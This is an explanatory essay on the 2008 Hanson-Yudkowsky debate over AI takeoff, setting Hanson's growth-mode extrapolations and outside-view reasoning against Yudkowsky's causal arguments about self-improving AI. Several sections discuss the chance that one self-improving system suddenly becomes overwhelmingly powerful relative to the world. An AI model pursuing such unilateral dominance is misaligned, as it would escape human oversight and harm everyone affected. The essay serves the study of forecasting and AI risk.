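# Hanson's "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and the reference-class dispute over AI takeoff

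## The 2008 debate and Hanson's growth forecast

"Abstraction, Not Analogy" is a short blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on 19 November 2008, during a long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They debated how fast machines would keep improving once they could think roughly as well as people, whether a single machine could come to dominate the world, and what kind of reasoning could settle such questions in advance. Hanson held that the study of economic growth already supplied suitable concepts, while Yudkowsky held that a self-improving AI would be too unlike anything in the economic record and that only reasoning about causes would work.

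Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained as a physicist and, according to Reason magazine's page on him, worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their exchange ran through November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected it, along with some earlier and later pieces.

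In this debate and later ones, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The teaching text *Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates the speed of that change from the date advanced AI arrives, so one can expect a fast takeoff that comes late or a slow one that comes soon. *Foom* is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. A takeoff is *local* if one system or project outgrows the rest of the world, rather than the whole economy taking off together.

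Two more terms, *inside view* and *outside view*, come from psychology. A forecaster takes an inside view by working from the details of the present case, and an outside view by ignoring those details and asking how similar past cases turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo illustrated the difference with an experience of Kahneman's, reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. He asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He could think of no reason why this team should do better. Those other teams are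 the *reference class*, the set of past cases on which an outside view is based.

Kahneman's team finished about eight years later. Writing afterwards in McKinsey Quarterly, he called the forecast's accuracy a fluke. He defended outside views on general grounds, saying they show roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

### From brains to industry

Hanson applied the same method to machine intelligence in June 2008. In his post *Outside View of Singularity*, he complained that nearly everyone writing about the subject imagined in detail how it might go and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in such stories. His reference class was the few times growth had suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If another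 such transition came and resembled the earlier ones, it would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month.

Hanson made the case at more length that same month in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. The magazine presented him as expecting a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that in his last draft he had said only that such a break "may" come and be just as dramatic.

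The numbers come from Hanson's technical paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which treats history as a few *growth modes*, long eras in which economic output doubles at a steady rate. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study output over such a long period, where earlier writers had studied population. The simplest version of his model adds up several exponential curves. A fast-growing curve that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the others and determines the overall growth rate.

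Hanson used different measures of growth for different eras. For animals, he used fossil evidence that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and that brain volume relative to body volume to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million. The two rates combine to (2/3)/70 + 1/50 ≈ 0.0295 doublings per million years, so the largest brain doubled in size about every 34 million years. For hunters, he used population, which grew from some 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago to some four million people on the eve of farming. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. For farming and industry, he used estimates of total world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong. Hanson joined the population and output figures on the grounds that, before industry, extra production mostly turned into extra people living near subsistence,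 so either quantity could stand in for the other.

Simple addition left one awkward result. Between farming and industry the best fit contained an additional mode with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson could not interpret and put down to the slowness of the industrial transition. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*, the "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) form that economists use for inputs to production:

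(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1 this is plain addition. A large *a* makes the switch abrupt, and an *a* close to zero blends the two modes over a very long time. In the CES version, three modes fitted the output record about as well as four had before, and the 58-year mode disappeared. Industry has not yet reached its full growth rate in this version. It is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the transition was only half complete in 2020. Hanson preferred the CES version.

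| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Speedup | Doubling time, CES | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 148× | 224,000 years | 152× |
| Farmers | 860 years | 267× | 909 years | 246× |
| Industry | 15 years | 57× (ignoring the 58-year mode) | 6.3 years | 144× |

### The extrapolation

Hanson assumes that the next speedup will equal one of the past ones, and divides industry's doubling time by that speedup to forecast the next doubling time.

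| If the next speedup equals that of | 15 years, simple-sum speedups | 6 years, simple-sum speedups | 6.3 years, CES speedups |
|---|---|---|---|
| hunters over brains | 37 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| farmers over hunters | 20 days | 8 days | 9 days |
| industry over farmers | 96 days | 38 days | 16 days |

The middle column takes the six-year figure from one model and the speedups from the other, so its 38 days should not count as a result of either. The published range seems to come from a similar mixture, though. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that past speedups of 60 to 250 times, applied to an economy that doubles in about 15 years, would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those speedups gives three weeks to three months. Dividing six years by them gives nine to 37 days, which is closer to the published range.

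In the paper, Hanson treated the models separately. The CES version gave doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, a range he called remarkably precise. He repeated the forecast, as seven to 16 days, in a 2004 essay, "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing", which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list for futurists. The simple sum, with the 58-year mode included, gave four candidates of roughly 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The precision therefore depends a good deal on the choice of model. An economy that doubles every four years would still grow several times faster than today's, but far more slowly than one that doubles every fortnight.

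The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson assumed that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. Hunting lasted for about nine and farming for about seven. Industry had already gone through about ten by 2008, which makes the next transition overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition comes by about 2075. Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late, although it got the eventual doubling time almost exactly right. He concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rates.

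### How much data stands behind it

Hanson based the forecast on three ratios, or two without the one that compares the size of brains with the size of a population. He conceded in the paper that brain growth is not directly comparable with growth in output.

Only two of the 54 points in the output record are earlier than 10,000 BC, in an era that lasted two million years. Hanson took those early population figures from anthropologists who had worked from genetic evidence. They said they could not reject steady exponential growth over the period, which is much weaker than finding it. For most of the later record, DeLong calculated output from population, using an assumed link between population growth and income. For recent centuries, DeLong (1998) also multiplied output per head by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for goods that did not exist in 1800. That factor equals two doublings,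 and Hanson gave the whole era about ten. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

With so few data points, other curves fit too. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, called Hanson's model sui generis and pointed out that it assumes the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but were too small to notice. Roodman's alternative has no separate eras. The growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to a power that he estimated at 0.55, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations on one accelerating curve. Taken literally, that curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, so smoothing out Hanson's steps does not make the forecast less extreme.

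Roodman did not think he had refuted the steps either. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's review *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he complained that hardly anyone, including Hanson, had systematically measured how well their models fit the data. He reported that output in 1820 looked improbably high under his own smooth model fitted to data up to 1700 (a p-value of about 0.1), and he accepted that growth may well accelerate in episodes. Garfinkel was more doubtful about the whole enterprise. He guessed that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the rises and falls in population before farming, in which case the hunting "mode" may not be a mode at all.

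Hanson's forecast implied that in 2020 the world economy would be doubling every twelve or thirteen years, on its way to every six, because the growth rate at the midpoint of a CES transition is the average of the old and new rates. By Roodman's figures, world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Roodman and DeLong measure output slightly differently, but growth was slower than Hanson forecast, which counts against the six-year doubling time on which the shortest forecasts rest.

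### Speed and locality

Although Hanson was the sceptic in this debate, he expected rapid change. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In the 2004 essay he sketched how a transition as gradual as the industrial one might feel: world growth of 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

Hanson thought the likely cause would be machines that could do nearly all human work. Energy, farming and manufacturing each take too small a share of spending for a breakthrough in one of them to speed up the whole economy, but about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Such machines would remove the labor bottleneck because factories could make them fast enough to meet demand. Hanson expected them to be *emulations*, computer models of scanned human brains, and stressed that his forecast did not require them to become smarter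 than people. Yudkowsky objected in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that copying human-level minds missed almost everything of interest in the prospect, above all better-designed brains.

In June 2008, Yudkowsky had also objected to the growth forecast itself. He suggested that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might cut the doubling time to about seven years, while an AI that could rewrite itself would not be limited to a doubling time as slow as a month. He thought it made no sense to predict one month for both. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. He did not claim that the growth rate would be the same whichever innovation came next, but he was rather uncertain which innovations would bring which rates.

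Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether the growth would be local than about how fast it would be. On 1 December Yudkowsky described his claim as a "fast, local" increase in capability, where "fast" meant weeks or hours, and noted that most critics objected to "fast" while Hanson objected to "local". Ten days later he said that his argument would hold just as well if the foom lasted two years.

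Hanson's case against a local takeoff started from the same history as his forecast. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he argued that the pioneers of each new growth mode gained on everyone else, but by less each time. He gave three reasons. Fewer generations now pass within one doubling, so a head start has less time to compound. People can now copy an insight, whereas its holders once had to displace everyone else. Economies also depend on one another over wider areas. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal on the rest of the world. In November he added the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team pioneered the mouse and hypertext, then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools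 need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison, and his reasons were part of the dispute over abstraction and analogy that followed.

In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1%, and as far as he could tell, Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

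Hanson was far less confident in the growth series. Yudkowsky asked him on the same day how surprised he would be if the sequence of exponentials just stopped, or if the next one came out too fast or too slow. Hanson gave a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2 that the series would not continue roughly as before, and added that this would be only one or two bits of surprise. An event with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise when it happens, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. By the same measure, the sudden rise of a single hand-coded AI would have carried more than six and a half bits of surprise for Hanson and a little over three for Yudkowsky, who gave it a probability of 10%.

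## Hanson's case for abstraction and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson's growth forecast treats brains, humans, farming and industry as earlier cases of the kind of event that machine minds will bring. Yudkowsky had objected to such reasoning in his June 2008 post "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes". He argued that two things that share one property need not share any other, and that people tend to argue from resemblance when they do not know how a thing works. His main example was someone who builds a neural network (a program of many simple linked units, loosely modelled on nerve cells) and expects it to be intelligent because it is highly parallel, like a brain, even though earthworms also have neurons. By contrast, a computer chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would perform it, and that proof would hold even if there were no abacuses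 for the chip to resemble.

The neural network example looks worse now that the leading AI systems are neural networks. LessWrong readers have argued over whether Yudkowsky was mocking the whole approach or only the inference from one shared feature. The inference was weak either way, since many brain-like networks were not intelligent. But anyone who had taken the resemblance as a hint would have ended up working on the right kind of system.

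Hanson protested at the time that he had not only listed resemblances but also tried to explain the pattern by deeper causes, such as how easily people copy one another's insights. Similarities that looked superficial to Yudkowsky might look like similar causal structure to someone who knew the relevant abstractions. Yudkowsky renewed his criticism on 18 November in "The Weak Inside View", and Hanson answered the next day with *Abstraction, Not Analogy*.

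### The hammer and the mask

Hanson's argument has five steps:

1. Every comparison relies on an abstraction, a description that keeps some details of a thing and drops the rest.
2. Which details to keep depends on what one wants to know.
3. So no feature is "deep" or "surface" in itself, and the proper test of an abstraction is whether it suits the purpose.
4. Academic studies of innovation and economic growth supply abstractions that suit the question of how machine minds will arrive.
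5. In terms of those abstractions, humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar.

He illustrated the general part of his case with a hammer. The energy it delivers depends on its length, the mass of its head and the percentage of energy that goes into recoil. To see that nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm, it is enough to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Its volume and mass determine how burdensome it is to carry in a tool kit. To predict when powered hammers will displace it, one compares the two tools by cost, weight and the human energy they require.

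Suppose a hammer and a mask have similar texture and colours. That similarity is a mere surface analogy to someone packing a tool kit, but it is what matters to someone choosing wall art. Hanson kept the word *analogy* for a fallback, in which a person who cannot find a relevant abstraction may compare features that people commonly find interesting and guess from those. Such guesses are poor because the features, whether or not they are on the surface, give too little insight into the question.

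Hanson gave no comparable support for his claims about growth. They come in the last paragraph, after the words "I claim", where he cited no growth study and named no feature that machine minds share with farming. He also left it unclear whether humans, farming and industry are similar to one another or to the event he wanted to forecast, and the forecast requires both. He did acknowledge that the remaining issue was how well his abstractions and Yudkowsky's suited the purpose.

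Hanson was right that relevance depends on purpose. Yudkowsky had already accepted something close to this in "The Weak Inside View", where he wrote that what counts as surface or deep depends on the change of context one tries to extrapolate past. He worried about extending a pattern after its causes change, in this case from growth that depends on human brains to growth that does not. Hanson's hammer example does not address that worry, because a hammer behaves the same way whether its owner hangs it on a wall or packs it in a box.

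### Where the boundary comes from

Yudkowsky first replied in a comment under the post. He wrote that listing humans, farming and industry as the previous major events of this kind assumed the point in dispute. His own example was the origin of life, which resembled no earlier event. Someone could still have modelled it from its parts, because the atoms in the first self-copying molecule behaved like atoms everywhere else. On this view, one can predict a wholly new thing if it is made of familiar parts. Yudkowsky would compare a self-improving AI only to the dawn of life, and only to convey the size of the event.

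This shows what causal reasoning could do in principle, but in "The First World Takeover", posted the same day as Hanson's piece, Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have managed it. He wondered whether, if shown only the first replicator, he would have foreseen birds or just expected it to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop. His best example of analogy failing therefore does not show that causal models succeed.

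Hanson replied by asking whether he had completely failed to communicate. He said that analogy and causal modelling were only two of many ways to use abstractions, as his list of hammers showed. He was open to other ways of thinking about the earlier events, though he had so far thought of them as sudden speedups in growth.

Yudkowsky answered at length in *Whence Your Abstractions?* on 20 November. He described an abstraction as a boundary around some possible things that people are meant to lump together when they make predictions. He therefore thought that to apply the word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

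Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to distinguish two ways of drawing such a boundary. An observer who has seen people die after drinking hemlock can put Socrates in the class of humans and predict that he will die too. A chemist can instead start from Socrates' biochemistry and predict that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. The chemist can do this without ever having seen a poisoning, after studying enough organic molecules to know how they behave. The observer's method works well for another human, but to apply it to an unfamiliar animal, the observer would need a causal reason to think that the animal's body works like a human's. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Hanson's outside view already relied on an inside view.

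Yudkowsky made the same point with Hanson's example of a hammer. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a hammer is to carry. Shape matters too, because a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but is awkward to fit in a tool kit. People notice that shape was left out when they imagine someone packing the pin, so thinking through the causes corrects the abstraction. Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's examples assessed the hammer directly and didn't draw new conclusions about it by grouping it with other objects, as the growth forecast does with AI.

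One reader thought the Socrates comparison unfair because it set a five-year-old's reasoning against a college graduate's. The reader suggested that the real problem was how much anyone knows about the mechanics of the thing in question. That seems right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Chemists know a great deal about coniine, but in 2008 nobody knew nearly as much about self-improving AI, so he was recommending a chemist's method to people who lacked the knowledge a chemist has.

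Hanson's original post referred to "the previous major singularities", but the 2013 book by Hanson and Yudkowsky has "transitions" instead, although its foreword mentions only minor updates, corrections and additional citations. The book keeps Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "singularity", which may puzzle readers because Hanson's post no longer contains it. The milder word makes it less plausible that Hanson's vocabulary had decided the question, but the grouping and Yudkowsky's objection to it are unchanged.

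Hanson made his best defence in the comments on *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He wrote that his abstractions came from the literature on economic growth and were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". He then used that literature's terms to describe Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which a mostly autonomous system, whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, suddenly grows faster because a feedback channel has widened. He added that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing abstractions for such systems.

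That supplies some of the argument missing from the original post, because it names features that an economy and a self-improving AI might share. It is a reasonable argument that growth economics is relevant, but much weaker support for the claim that humans, farming and industry belong in one class with AI. Hanson constructed the sequence of growth modes himself, in work the book's notes list as an unpublished manuscript, and other economists' work on feedback and knowledge is not evidence for it.

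### Abstractions near and far

Hanson turned this appeal to tested ideas into a general rule on 3 December, in "Test Near, Apply Far". He argued that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should show that they work on subjects with plenty of data before applying them to remote ones. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast distant topics. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted such markets should test them on questions with many similar forecasts over a short period and rival methods to compare. Likewise, a physicist who invents a new kind of matter to explain the vast voids in the distant universe should first look for it, or try to make it, close to home.

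Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have applied to the arrival of human intelligence, if a forecaster could use only abstractions tested before then. Hanson found it hard to say what evidence such a forecaster would have had, and conceded that some might not have had enough "to do a decent job". The rule therefore gives forecasters a reason to distrust untested abstractions, but the tested ones may still be of little use in a particular case.

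In "Underconstrained Abstractions", the next day, Yudkowsky argued that a good fit to history is also less reassuring than it sounds, because many different abstractions can fit the same history. He took his example from growth economics itself. In theories of *recombinant growth*, new ideas come from combinations of old ones. If *N* ideas exist and researchers combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

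*N*! / (3!(*N* − 3)!)

Ten ideas give 120 combinations of three, and a hundred give 161,700. Possible ideas soon far outnumber the people available to examine them, so growth depends on the supply of people. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) similarly concludes that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in generating ideas than in turning them into usable form.

Yudkowsky objected that only one proposition in this theory affects its predictions, that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. Historical data can support at most that proposition, not the claim that ideas arise in threes, or by combination at all. He thought anyone who tried to build an AI on that principle would quickly find it useless. He was right about the mathematics, because the formula for combinations has almost no effect on the growth rate in Weitzman's model, where growth comes to be limited by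 the capacity to process ideas.

The formula can also produce a very different history. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the site New Things Under the Sun, models what happens when good ideas keep combining without that limit. Growth looks roughly exponential for five periods and explodes from the sixth, a pattern the article likens to income per head over the past two thousand years. Hanson's steps and Roodman's smooth curve both fit much of the same historical record.

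Hanson asked whether he was supposed to conclude that growth economics was useless or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if growth economics was a fine theory for its usual purposes, but he wanted Hanson to consider how tightly the data constrained Hanson's own abstractions.

The two then argued over what "vetted" meant. Hanson offered his paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" as an early and crude example of the approach he favored. Yudkowsky read it and found that it simply assumed computing, and with it machine labor, would keep getting cheaper, and that it included no minds that thought faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it stopped being vetted, and whether a model of Yudkowsky's own with no more additions would count as equally good. If Hanson could not state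 the criterion, Yudkowsky argued, he might be applying it only to models whose conclusions he disliked.

A reader wondered why one should not average over all the candidate models, and suspected that academics insist on vetted models to stop people from choosing whichever one gives the most emotionally compelling prediction. Hanson answered that there was no sharp line between vetted and unvetted abstractions. Some are better vetted than others, and some new applications are closer than others to the area where researchers vetted the abstraction. He had no rule against unvetted ideas and asked only that people's confidence reflect these differences.

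This standard is sensible, but it is not the even-handed criterion Yudkowsky had asked for, because two people can easily disagree about how far an application is from an abstraction's original domain. It also counts against Hanson's forecast, which applies ideas about growth to conditions far from modern economies, though to his credit he had already admitted considerable doubt that the growth series would continue. It counts more heavily against Yudkowsky, because nobody had vetted his main abstraction.

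### Optimization on the same test

Yudkowsky's abstraction was the *optimization process*, anything that can hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Car parts jumbled at random almost never form a vehicle, so whatever produces cars must be searching effectively. He measured the improbability of such results in bits. A pattern with 40 bits of optimization would turn up by chance about once in a trillion (2⁴⁰) random samples. Natural selection and human intelligence both produce results far less likely than that.

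In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" (June 2008), Yudkowsky separated the *object level*, what an optimizer improves, from the *meta level*, how the optimizer works. Natural selection improved cats, but cats did not improve natural selection. Similarly, human science advanced while the structure of the brain stayed the same. Changes rarely affected the meta level, but when they did, as with sex and science, progress sped up. An AI that could rewrite itself completely would have no protected meta level, so he expected its progress to look nothing like the past.

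Hanson tried to test this against history the same month, in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He took it to imply a ranking:

| Type of innovation | Examples | Expected effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A new dominant optimizer | natural selection, brains with culture, a fully self-rewriting AI | the largest speedups |
| A change in how the optimizer works | cells, sex, writing, science | much smaller speedups |
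| An important object-level innovation | farming, on Yudkowsky's account | smaller still |

The historical record did not match the ranking well. One list of dramatic events in the fossil record dates the first cells to 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria to 3.5 billion, single cells with nuclei to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction among such cells to 1.1 billion and animals to 0.6 billion. Hanson counted perhaps two of these five as changes in how natural selection worked and none as a new optimizer, though he acknowledged that the fossil record was poor. More recently, humans, farming and industry had brought speedups of similar size, whereas the ranking implied that the speedup from humans should be much the largest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Scientific thinking had arisen in many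 times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

Yudkowsky felt "a bit overinterpreted". Farming had not crossed his mind as a major innovation. When he did consider it, he thought it mattered because it fed many more people and its surpluses led to cities, specialists and eventually writing. Hanson then asked why, if past speedups had no particular connection with changes at the meta level, anyone should expect a future change at that level to cause a speedup.

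Yudkowsky gave his fuller answer on 21 November in "Observing Optimization". He argued that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast an optimizer works. For example, a new breed of wolf that used 10% more energy and hunted 20% better might replace the old breed, yet the same prey would support fewer wolves. Better weapons may likewise reduce a human population. He would measure the speed of natural selection by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected sexual reproduction to have shortened that time, but he did not know whether it should have produced more species or fewer. Hanson's growth modes, he argued, described what had happened but not what caused it, so they could not contradict a causal account.

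The wolf is a fair objection to Hanson's measure, but it also leaves very little historical evidence that could count against the optimization theory. In "Life's Story Continues", published the same day, Yudkowsky allowed that an object-level innovation could have a huge effect and that growth could accelerate without any change at the meta level. He treated whether cells counted as a meta-level change as a matter of taste, and joked when he came to DNA that his abstractions were "already breaking down". Hanson replied that the effect of an innovation evidently depended on a lot more than whether it was "meta", which was close to what Yudkowsky had just written.

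Yudkowsky did appeal to data in one place. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he saw no sign that evolution had needed, say, a thousand times as much selection pressure to produce them. He inferred that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson thought the factor of four was far from enough to show this, and suggested that a proper version of the argument would be publishable.

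When Hanson asked what data Yudkowsky could connect his abstractions to, Yudkowsky said it depended on how much he wanted from them. He needed a close fit to forecast a doubling time, but not to answer obvious questions, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period. He wrongly treated whether AI could have a smooth, slow takeoff as another obvious question. The answer depends on how much extra progress each increase in resources buys and how soon the easy improvements run out, and Yudkowsky had just admitted he did not know the shape of such curves even for a population of wolves. By 2013, he had made this question the central problem of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calling it "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

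## When past cases can guide a forecast

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in October 2005, on the futurist mailing list extropy-chat, about using past cases to forecast when AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) maintained that no outside view of that date existed. He argued that an outside view needs data that are nearly "independent and identically distributed", like repeated throws of one die, and that Kahneman's team could take one because other curriculum projects were so obviously its reference class.

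Hanson had suggested putting AI in the class of all cases where someone predicted an event and said it was unlike anything before it. Forecasters could then count how often such events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone choosing this class already had a good idea of what it would show. He asked why they shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a list of the relevant cases either, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and would probably remember the cases that suited their thesis.

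Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that the psychology paper they were discussing included no such strict condition. Its warning was that people treat important problems as unique even when they have relevant statistics. He argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He compared this to the success of simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition even though the world is not linear.

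Linear models do well where forecasters have many past cases with known results, and nobody had collected any for Hanson's reference class. His suggestion was still reasonable. A researcher could have set the rules for which cases to include before looking at the outcomes, which would have answered much of Yudkowsky's objection.

### Trends and their causes

By 2008 Yudkowsky had a fuller account of where past cases help. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, matched three kinds of problem with three methods:

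| Problem | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each part behaves in a precisely predictable way | Strong inside view: calculate the result from the parts | The path of the first moon rocket |
| Many past cases had similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic | Outside view: expect the usual result | Finishing a textbook |
| The thing is new, and the underlying causes have changed | Weak inside view: reason loosely about the causes | An AI that improves itself |

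A forecaster using a weak inside view draws only qualitative conclusions, and only when the support strongly favors one side. Yudkowsky, for example, thought he could perhaps say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should halve.

He illustrated his worry about extending a pattern after its causes change with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors that fit on an area of chip. In 2008 he accepted extending the trend to 2015, but not past the arrival of machines far smarter than people. His reason was that human engineers produce the trend, and their neurons have always run at the same speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he expected chips to improve faster too.

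In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalled putting this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001. Kurzweil's chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain and later a billion brains, all on the same trend. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought that this treated the trend as fundamental and the engineers as a detail. He answered with an extrapolation that he called equally naive. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers themselves run on the computers. The next doubling then takes nine months, the one after it four and a half, and so on:

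18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

After 36 months the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe this figure and was not necessarily committed to the shape of the curve. But he thought faster engineers would beat the old trend unless chips happened to become much harder to design just as AIs took over the work.

A reader of the 2008 post pointed out that the causes of Moore's law had kept changing. Each generation of chips had needed more help from computers in its design than the last, but the doubling time had not shortened because the design problems had also become harder. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to take the disagreement further. The reader was right that a trend can survive a change in its causes, but having computers assist human engineers is a much smaller change than having computers replace them.

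Economists call Yudkowsky's worry the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. Economists had observed the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped restraining inflation so that unemployment would fall further, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model things the policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

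This counts more against Kurzweil than against Hanson, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would be unfair to model one dispute on the other. Kurzweil extended a single trend through a change in its causes. Every entry in Hanson's growth series is already such a change, and Hanson extrapolated from the sizes of the jumps. But his forecast still faces the questions Yudkowsky raised in 2008 about why the jumps were similar in size and whether the same reasons still hold. We can't answer them from the growth figures. Yudkowsky had no finished answer either, since in 2013 he was still proposing that someone build the causal model Lucas's method calls for.

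### The homework studies

Much of the outside view's good reputation comes from experiments on everyday planning. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, reexamined what these experiments support.

In one study, researchers asked people to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only when they would finish, said four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. They would have made a better forecast by simply repeating that answer.

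Yudkowsky imagined the evidence behind such advice as a long list of students, with the dates they predicted they would finish and the dates they did. Another list showed that students became more optimistic when they pictured the details. A new student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. This time she plans to finish eight days early. A sensible forecaster would predict one day early and disregard her explanation of why this time will be different.

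That forecaster uses the finishing dates to support the forecast of one day, and the evidence about optimistic planning to support ignoring her explanation. Hanson's growth figures could at most support a forecast, as the finishing dates do. Nobody had a set of cases in which forecasters adjusted an estimate like his and did worse, so the only evidence against adjusting it was about homework and shopping. Yet at the end of *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson had written that inside views are popular partly because they show off inside knowledge, and had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception.

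I find no good answer to this in Hanson's replies.

 The growth series still counts as evidence after this argument, but it loses its claim to be the last word.

Yudkowsky was also answering a LessWrong user called taw, who had dismissed the whole subject with a reference class of his own. Together with Hanson's class and one that Yudkowsky made up for the occasion, that gave three:

| Proposed by | Reference class | Forecast for AI |
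|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is coming | Nothing happens, since such beliefs have a success rate of 0% |
| Hanson | Past jumps to faster growth | The whole economy speeds up and doubles every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | New kinds of optimization: the origin of life, and human design as opposed to evolution | A break so large that anyone who expected continuity looks far too cautious |

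Yudkowsky called this *reference class tennis*, an exchange in which each side answers the other's reference class with its own. He complained that any outcome would seem to vindicate somebody. If a local takeoff happened, people could say AI had resembled the origin of life. If a general speedup happened, they could say it had resembled farming. If nothing happened, they could say the excitement had resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

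The three classes conflict less than the comparison to tennis suggests. Taw's class consists of beliefs that a new world is coming, so its record helps us judge how far to trust people who announce one. Hanson's consists of speedups that did occur, and is mainly useful for estimating the size of the next one. A reader could accept both and conclude that people who predict a new world are usually wrong, but that growth changes enormously when it does change.

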